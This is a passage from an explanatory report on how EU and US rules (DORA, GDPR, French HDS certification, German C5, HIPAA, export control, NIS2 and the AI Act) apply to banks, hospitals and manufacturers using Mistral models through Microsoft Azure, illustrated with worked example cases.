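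These rules are useful for a planned departure, such as one prompted by a price increase or a retired model. They offer little help with a sudden suspension, because they depend on the old supplier being able to keep working for another three months. The hospital should therefore keep up-to-date copies of its documents, instructions and test cases outside Azure, and of the model's weights if it has the right to them. Banks must prepare an exit plan under their own sector's rules, and could usefully rehearse it by running one real application for a day without Microsoft.

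## What the rules require of banks, hospitals and manufacturers

Banks must follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU regulation that has set common rules for financial firms' technology risks since January 2025. One of its requirements is an exit plan. Hospitals and manufacturers have no single equivalent. They must follow separate rules on patient data, professional secrecy, export control and cybersecurity, several of which differ between countries. None of these rules bans Mistral's models or Microsoft's cloud, but some of the products in the July agreement meet them far more easily than others.

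### A bank that summarises loan files

Suppose a bank in Milan uses a Mistral model to summarise loan files of accounts, tax returns and letters. A loan officer reads the summary, checks the originals where necessary and decides whether to lend. Such uses are becoming common, and nearly nine in ten significant euro area banks already use generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026).

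The bank must first decide whether the model supports a "critical or important function", broadly one whose failure would seriously harm its finances, its services or its compliance with the law. That depends on how much the bank relies on the model. If it handles 400 files a day and each summary saves half an hour, the model saves 200 hours of reading a day, the work of about 27 people. The bank can cope with an outage if it still has those people, but may have to stop lending if it has moved them to other jobs. A pilot project can therefore become critical without any change to the software, and the bank must then inform its supervisor.

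DORA requires every financial firm to keep a register of its contracts for technology services and to mark those that support critical or important functions (EUR-Lex). For Foundry, the bank would enter Microsoft as the supplier. If Microsoft processes the files in Mistral's data centres, Mistral might belong in the register too, as a subcontractor. An agent in Copilot Studio that uses Medium 3.5 has two suppliers, Microsoft and Mistral. The European Banking Authority's new guidelines on outside suppliers do not change these requirements, because they cover services other than technology (Morrison Foerster, *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management*, 2026).

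### The contract clauses

DORA also prescribes what the contract must contain, with stricter requirements for critical or important functions:

| Requirement | Foundry | Copilot Studio with Medium 3.5 | Azure Local |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places of processing, with advance notice of changes | The EU DataZone limits processing to the EU, and the contract should confirm it | Mistral's standard terms permit transfers outside Europe | The bank's own site |
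| Service levels | Available for production models, not previews | The bank must agree them with Mistral | The bank runs the model, and Microsoft's support terms cover the software |
| Full inspection and audit rights, for critical functions | The bank needs them in its Microsoft contract | Mistral's standard terms are too narrow | The bank can inspect its own system, but needs rights over any outside support |
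| A transition period after termination, for critical functions | The bank must agree one | The bank must agree one with both suppliers | The model can keep running, if the licences allow it |

The service-level clause rules out the newest general-purpose models in production for now. A contract for a critical function must set precise performance targets, and even a contract for a less important service must describe its service levels. Large 4 and Medium 3.5 are previews in Foundry, and Microsoft offers no service-level agreement for previews, so the Milan bank should use them only for tests. In production, it could use OCR 4 to read the scans and Large 3 to write the summaries, although Mistral is retiring Large 3.

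For a critical function, DORA requires that the bank and its supervisor have "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit" over the supplier. Mistral's standard addendum allows only one audit a year, so the bank would need a separate agreement. DORA allows a different form of assurance where an inspection would affect other customers' rights. A bank might accept independent audit reports from a cloud provider for routine checks, but it should keep the right to inspect when those reports are not enough.

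### Concentration and exit

Before signing a contract for a critical function, the bank must consider whether it could easily replace the supplier, and whether it already depends on the same supplier or a closely connected one. Choosing Mistral in Foundry gives the bank a second model developer but not a second cloud provider. If its email, documents and loan database already run on Microsoft's services, the model adds to that dependence. The bank should also count the model developer as a dependency, even if they have no direct contract, because the American order of June 2026 cut off Foundry customers through a developer, Anthropic.

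Self-hosting Large 4 on Linux would reduce the bank's dependence on Microsoft more than Azure Local would, although it would still have to manage the system under DORA's general rules on technology risk. In November 2026, the European Central Bank advised financial firms to map their dependence on AI and cloud suppliers and to plan fallbacks across several providers and regions, according to Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA*. A second Azure region would help if a data centre failed, but not if the bank lost its Azure account.

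DORA requires a documented and tested exit plan for critical functions. RegTech Analyst's *How DORA redefines ICT exit planning for financial firms* warns that moving a system and checking its controls often takes far longer than the contract's notice period. Suppose the Milan bank needs 45 days to vet a new host, 30 to connect it to the loan files and 40 to test the summaries. That adds up to 115 days, nearly twice a 60-day notice period. The bank should negotiate a longer transition or do some of the work in advance, such as vetting a second host.

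### Direct supervision of critical suppliers

The EU's three financial supervisory authorities can designate a technology supplier as critical to the financial system and supervise it directly. They consider how many important firms depend on the supplier, including through subcontractors, and how hard it would be to replace. For their first designations, they collected financial firms' registers, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025).

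In November 2025, the European Supervisory Authorities designated 19 suppliers as critical technology providers to the financial sector. ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) includes Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited but not Mistral. It also includes Orange and Capgemini, which own the French cloud provider Bleu, but not Bleu itself.

A lead overseer, one of the three authorities, can demand documents from Microsoft, inspect its premises and recommend changes. If a supplier refuses to provide information or admit inspectors, the overseer can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. A supplier with €100 billion of annual turnover could be fined up to about €2.7 million a day, or about €500 million over six months.

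These fines do not apply if a supplier ignores a recommendation. Instead, national supervisors can make banks suspend or end their use of the service as a last resort, which would put much of the burden on the banks. The overseer can inspect premises outside the EU only if the supplier consents and the host country does not object. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, reported doubts about how much control European authorities would gain over American cloud providers.

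Mistral may join the list later. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, indicated that AI companies were interested in joining. The officials gave no timetable. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the list. DORA also lets suppliers apply for designation themselves, which might help Mistral win banks' trust.

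Designation does not certify a supplier's quality, and a bank may use a supplier that is not on the list. The Milan bank remains fully responsible whether or not its supplier is designated. This responsibility matters because outside suppliers caused a third of the technology failures covered by the first annual DORA report, according to *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026).

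### A hospital that drafts discharge letters

A discharge letter tells a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital, which drugs the patient now takes and what should happen next. A hospital might use a Mistral model to draft these letters from its records and have a doctor correct and sign each one.

The GDPR bans processing health data unless an exception applies. One exception covers medical care under the responsibility of a professional bound by secrecy, so a hospital will not normally need each patient's consent to use a drafting tool. It does need suitable security and a written contract with any supplier that processes the data on its behalf. It must also assess the risks to patients before processing health records on a large scale.

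The hospital must also send no more data than the task requires. Its software could replace the patient's name and address with placeholders and restore them when the draft returns. The records would still be personal data, because the hospital could identify the patient, but a leak would do less harm.

Microsoft's data protection terms serve as the hospital's supplier contract for production models in Foundry. In Copilot Studio, the hospital would need suitable terms from Mistral, whose standard addendum does not list health records as covered data. On Azure Local or its own Linux servers, the hospital needs a supplier contract only with companies that can see patient data, such as a maintenance contractor.

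#### France's certification for health data hosts

In France, a company that hosts health data for others needs HDS (*hébergeur de données de santé*) certification. Version 2.0 is now fully in effect, and a decree of March 2026 added data sovereignty duties from September, according to National Law Review's *V2.0 Certification of French Health Data Hosting Service Providers (HDS)* (2026). Google Cloud, which holds the new certification, describes it as covering storage within the European Economic Area. Hosts must also tell customers if foreign law could expose the data. Unlike the stricter SecNumCloud qualification, HDS does not exclude American companies.

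Microsoft obtained HDS certification in 2018, but the certificate covers only some Azure regions. A 2024 version of Microsoft's *Health Data Hosting (HDS) France* lists four: France Central, France South, North Europe in Ireland and West Europe in the Netherlands. A 2021 Microsoft contract amendment for French health data, available from the reseller Bechtle, lists the same four.

Large 4 runs in Sweden Central, which is not one of the four regions covered by the certificate. Large 3 is available in France Central, but its EU DataZone deployment lets Microsoft process a request in any EU member state, including outside those four regions. Microsoft states that its compliance commitments still apply to such deployments, but this statement cannot extend the certificate to other regions.

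A lawyer might argue that a model that stores nothing between requests does not "host" the letters. The argument is weaker if the hospital keeps conversation histories in Foundry, or if Microsoft sets text aside for abuse review. A French hospital should get Microsoft's current version 2.0 certificate and written confirmation that it covers the exact model and deployment type.

The hospital could stay within a certified region by renting virtual machines with GPUs in France Central, if enough are available, and installing Large 4's open weights on them. It would have to run the model itself and check that the certificate covers those machines. Foundry's managed compute could be an alternative if it supports a suitable Mistral model. Microsoft applies its data, privacy and security commitments there too.

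A hospital that runs Azure Local for its own patients does not need HDS certification for that system, because it is not hosting data for someone else. If it also offered the drafting tool to neighbouring hospitals, it would become a host and would probably need certification. An outside company that administers the servers may need it too.

Some French health bodies are choosing European hosts instead. The Health Data Hub, the public body that gives researchers access to French health data, is moving from Microsoft to the French cloud company Scaleway. The platform will hold a copy of the main national health database. Mobile Europe's *Scaleway to replace Microsoft in hosting French Health Data Hub* reports that the selection involved more than 350 technical criteria and that Scaleway has HDS certification. This move involves a research database, not discharge letters, and there is no public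 sign that it includes Mistral's models.

#### German cloud rules and professional secrecy

German hospitals that process patient data in a cloud need a supplier with a C5 attestation, an auditor's report based on security criteria from Germany's federal cybersecurity agency. Since July 2025 the law has required a Type 2 attestation, for which the auditor tests whether the security measures worked over a period of time, rather than only checking their design on a given date, as in Type 1. The hospital must also carry out the measures listed in the report for customers, such as managing its own users' access. The data must stay in Germany, the rest of the European Economic Area, Switzerland, or a country whose data protection the European Commission accepts. In that last case, the company processing the data also needs an establishment in Germany.

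German doctors also face criminal penalties under section 203 of the Criminal Code if they reveal patients' secrets. They may share what is necessary with an outside technology supplier, but must make sure the supplier is bound to secrecy. Gosign, which sells access to AI models, reported in August 2026 that it had a signed secrecy undertaking for Mistral Medium through Azure. A hospital that buys directly from Microsoft should get its own undertaking rather than rely on Gosign's.

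Gosign also recommends blocking the global endpoint by organisational policy. Otherwise a developer could send German patients' records outside the EU by choosing the wrong deployment type. A hospital can set this policy before anyone starts building the drafting tool.

#### HIPAA in the United States

American hospitals must follow HIPAA, the federal law on health information. A supplier that handles identifiable patient data on a hospital's behalf must sign a business associate agreement. The agreement limits how the supplier may use the data, requires it to protect the data and report breaches, and extends the same duties to its subcontractors. A cloud provider must sign one even if it stores only encrypted records and does not hold the decryption key.

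Microsoft includes a HIPAA business associate agreement in its standard terms for covered services. A hospital in Boston could use Large 3 in Foundry's US DataZone after confirming that the agreement covers the model. For Medium 3.5 in Copilot Studio, it would also need an agreement with Mistral. The hospital needs no such agreement for a model it runs on its own servers if no supplier can see patient data, but it would need one if it sent logs containing patients' details to Microsoft's support engineers. HIPAA has no official product certification, so a supplier's claim to be "HIPAA compliant" cannot replace the agreement.

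#### Do the certificates cover Mistral's models?

No public certificate names Medium 3.5, OCR 4 or Large 4. Auditors generally examine cloud services rather than individual models, and Microsoft's *Cloud services in audit scope* explains that different audits may cover different services. A model in Foundry may therefore benefit from a certificate for Foundry, but not from every certificate that mentions Azure.

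| Hospital | What it needs from a cloud supplier | What to confirm for a Mistral model in Foundry |
|---|---|---|
| French | HDS certification | Version 2.0, the Foundry service, and every region that may process the letters |
| German | C5 Type 2 attestation and a secrecy undertaking | The service in the auditor's report, and a block on global deployments |
| American | A business associate agreement | Coverage of the exact model and its release stage |

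None of these documents shows whether the letters are accurate, so the hospital must still test the model on its own records and make sure doctors have time to check the drafts.

### A plant that analyses fault reports and controlled drawings

Suppose engineers at a precision pump factory in Stuttgart want a Mistral model to compare fault reports with technical drawings and suggest why a part failed. Some of the drawings fall under export control because they describe pumps with both civilian and military uses.

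Under EU law, a trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. Giving a drawing to a supplier under a duty of confidentiality does not normally end the protection, but letting employees paste drawings into any AI service might. The plant should restrict who can use the model, forbid the supplier to train on its data, and check whether its contracts with customers bar it from sharing their drawings with a cloud provider.

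Export control rules are stricter about where a drawing goes. Under the EU's dual-use regulation, sending controlled technology electronically to a place outside the EU can be an export, even if nobody there reads it. A plant that sends a controlled drawing with a question about a cracked pump through Foundry's Global Standard could therefore be exporting it. The plant might have a licence or be able to use a general authorisation, which covers many exports to the United States and several other countries, but Global Standard does not let it choose which country the drawing goes to.

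The EU DataZone avoids this problem for most dual-use drawings, because they can usually move between member states without a licence. Military drawings and some especially sensitive technology still need one. The plant should also ask whether support staff outside the EU could open the data. Copilot Studio has no setting like the EU DataZone for Medium 3.5, so it is a poor choice for these drawings.

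Azure Local can keep the drawings inside the plant, but export control still applies there. The model's answer may also be controlled if it repeats a tolerance or a manufacturing step from a drawing. A search index of the drawings, or a model fine-tuned on them, may be controlled as well. If a drawing contains controlled American technology, US rules may also restrict which nationalities can see it. The plant must therefore apply the drawings' access rules to the AI system, so that it doesn't search folders for employees who aren't allowed to open them.

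#### Cybersecurity under NIS2

NIS2 is an EU cybersecurity directive that member states put into effect through national laws. It covers medium-sized and large makers of machinery, vehicles, electronics, electrical equipment and medical devices, among others. It also covers many hospitals, while banks follow DORA's more specific rules.

The pump maker must manage the risks from its suppliers, control access, and plan how to keep working after an attack. Its directors must approve these measures and can be liable if the company breaks the rules. After a serious incident, the company has 24 hours to warn the authorities, 72 hours to give a fuller account, and normally a month to submit a final report.

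The plant can meet these duties with any of the products, but each requires different work. In Foundry, Microsoft secures the servers, and the plant needs a contract that requires Microsoft to report incidents quickly enough. In Copilot Studio, the plant also needs prompt reports from Mistral. On Azure Local, the plant's own staff have to detect an attack, preserve the evidence and install the fix. A system with no outside connection is harder to attack remotely, but someone can still bring in malicious software with an update or on a laptop.

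#### Delay and lost connections

Avoiding network delay is a good reason to run some industrial models on site, but not necessarily a large language model. A camera that inspects a part every half-second may not be able to wait for a distant data centre. But when an engineer asks about a fault report, a large language model may take several seconds to write the answer, so an extra tenth of a second on the network would hardly matter.

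The Stuttgart plant could use two models, as in Microsoft's factory example, but keep only the camera's model beside the machine and run the language model elsewhere.

Lost connections are a stronger reason. A network that works 99.9% of the time is down for nearly nine hours a year, and one long failure could leave a night shift without help. liranlyabock_microsoft reports that early users of Foundry Local wanted it for uses including predictive maintenance on remote equipment and safety monitoring close to the machines.

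The plant could send ordinary fault reports to Foundry and keep controlled drawings on a local server. Fault reports often contain a photograph or excerpt of a drawing, so this works only if staff or software can reliably separate the two. Otherwise, the plant should process both on site.

### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU AI Act sorts AI systems mainly by use, so the same Mistral model can be part of both a high-risk system and an ordinary one. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval. Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026) reviews the revised timelines.

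The Milan bank is the most likely of the three to run a high-risk system. The Act lists systems that assess a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, but not those that assess companies. A tool that only summarises a person's loan file might be exempt from the high-risk rules because it only prepares for a human decision. It would lose that exemption if it profiled the applicant, for example by rating how reliably they are likely to repay. The bank must document its reasoning if it decides the tool is exempt.

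The GDPR could apply even if the officer formally makes the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A summary that ends with "recommend refusal" could also count as an automated decision if officers almost always follow it. The bank should leave recommendations out of the summaries or treat the tool as part of the lending decision.

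The hospital's tool is probably not high-risk while it only turns existing records into a letter. If it started suggesting a diagnosis or changing a dose, it might become a medical device, and it would be high-risk if an outside body had to assess it. The plant's fault analysis is unlikely to be high-risk either. A system that decides when to stop a machine to protect a worker would need a separate legal review under both the AI Act and machinery law.

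For a high-risk use, the duties fall on several parties:

| Party | Role | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Develops the general-purpose model | Document the model, inform companies that build on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content |
| Microsoft | Supplies the platform | Agree in writing to give the system's developer the information and technical access it needs |
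| A customer that builds the system | Provider of the high-risk system | Manage risks, document and test the system, enable record-keeping and human oversight, and complete the required assessment |
| A customer that uses the system | Deployer | Assign trained people to oversee it, monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months and inform the people affected |

If the Milan bank built its own credit assessment tool with Foundry, it would be both provider and deployer. It would also have to assess the tool's effects on applicants' rights before first using it. Building an agent in Copilot Studio would not shift these duties to Microsoft, because the bank would be choosing to use a general tool for credit decisions. Microsoft would have more duties if it sold a finished credit assessment system under its own name.

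Mistral's duties already apply. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks, and the Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Mistral used 3,800 GPUs for roughly two months to train Large 4:

3,800 GPUs × 60 days × 86,400 seconds = about 20 billion GPU-seconds

If each GPU performed between 500 trillion and 1,000 trillion useful calculations a second, training took between 1 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, so Large 4 is probably at or above the limit. Its open weights do not exempt Mistral from these extra duties.

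In August 2026, the European Commission used its enforcement powers over model developers for the first time, requesting information about security, safety and copyright. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, did not say which companies had received the requests. A bank can ask Mistral for the documentation that Mistral must give to companies building on its models, but the bank cannot tell from that documentation whether its own tool treats loan applicants fairly.

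### Named customers and published results

As of early December 2026, no deployment of a Mistral model by a named bank, hospital or manufacturer under the July agreement had been publicly documented. In the July press release, Microsoft wrote that organisations in these sectors were running AI where control and resilience are mandatory, but it named none of them. In its announcement of Large 4, Microsoft named one early adopter, Blackbox AI, which sells a coding platform to businesses. It quoted Blackbox AI's chief executive on customer choice and trust, but gave no measurements.

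Better-known customers adopted Mistral's models before the agreement, and the banks among them chose to run the models themselves:

| Customer | What it announced | Where the models run |
|---|---|---|
| HSBC, a British bank | A partnership in December 2025 covering several kinds of work, including financial analysis and translation | The bank's own systems |
| BNP Paribas, a French bank | An agreement in 2024 covering Mistral's commercial models | The bank's own data centres, through an internal platform |
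| Stellantis, a carmaker | Work on an in-car assistant, engineering and manufacturing | No public sign of a Microsoft product |
| ASML, a maker of chip manufacturing machines | An investment in Mistral in 2025, with plans to use its models in products and operations | No public sign of a Microsoft product |
| Schneider Electric and Doctolib | Endorsements of Mistral Large on Azure in 2024 | Azure, though Doctolib described only a trial |

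The examples of HSBC and BNP Paribas show that large banks will use Mistral's models when the banks can host the models themselves. They are weak evidence that banks would use the models through Foundry or Copilot Studio, where another company runs them. ASML works under strict export controls, but its plans do not show how it would handle a controlled drawing. There is no comparable public example of a hospital using a Mistral model to write discharge letters.

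These customers also haven't published figures that isolate the effect of a Mistral model on accuracy, cost or working time. A bank that asks Microsoft or Mistral for a reference customer should find out which model and product that customer uses, how many real files it tested, and whether the reported savings include the time staff spend checking. In the Milan example, if officers took ten minutes to check each summary, the daily saving would fall from 200 hours to about 133.
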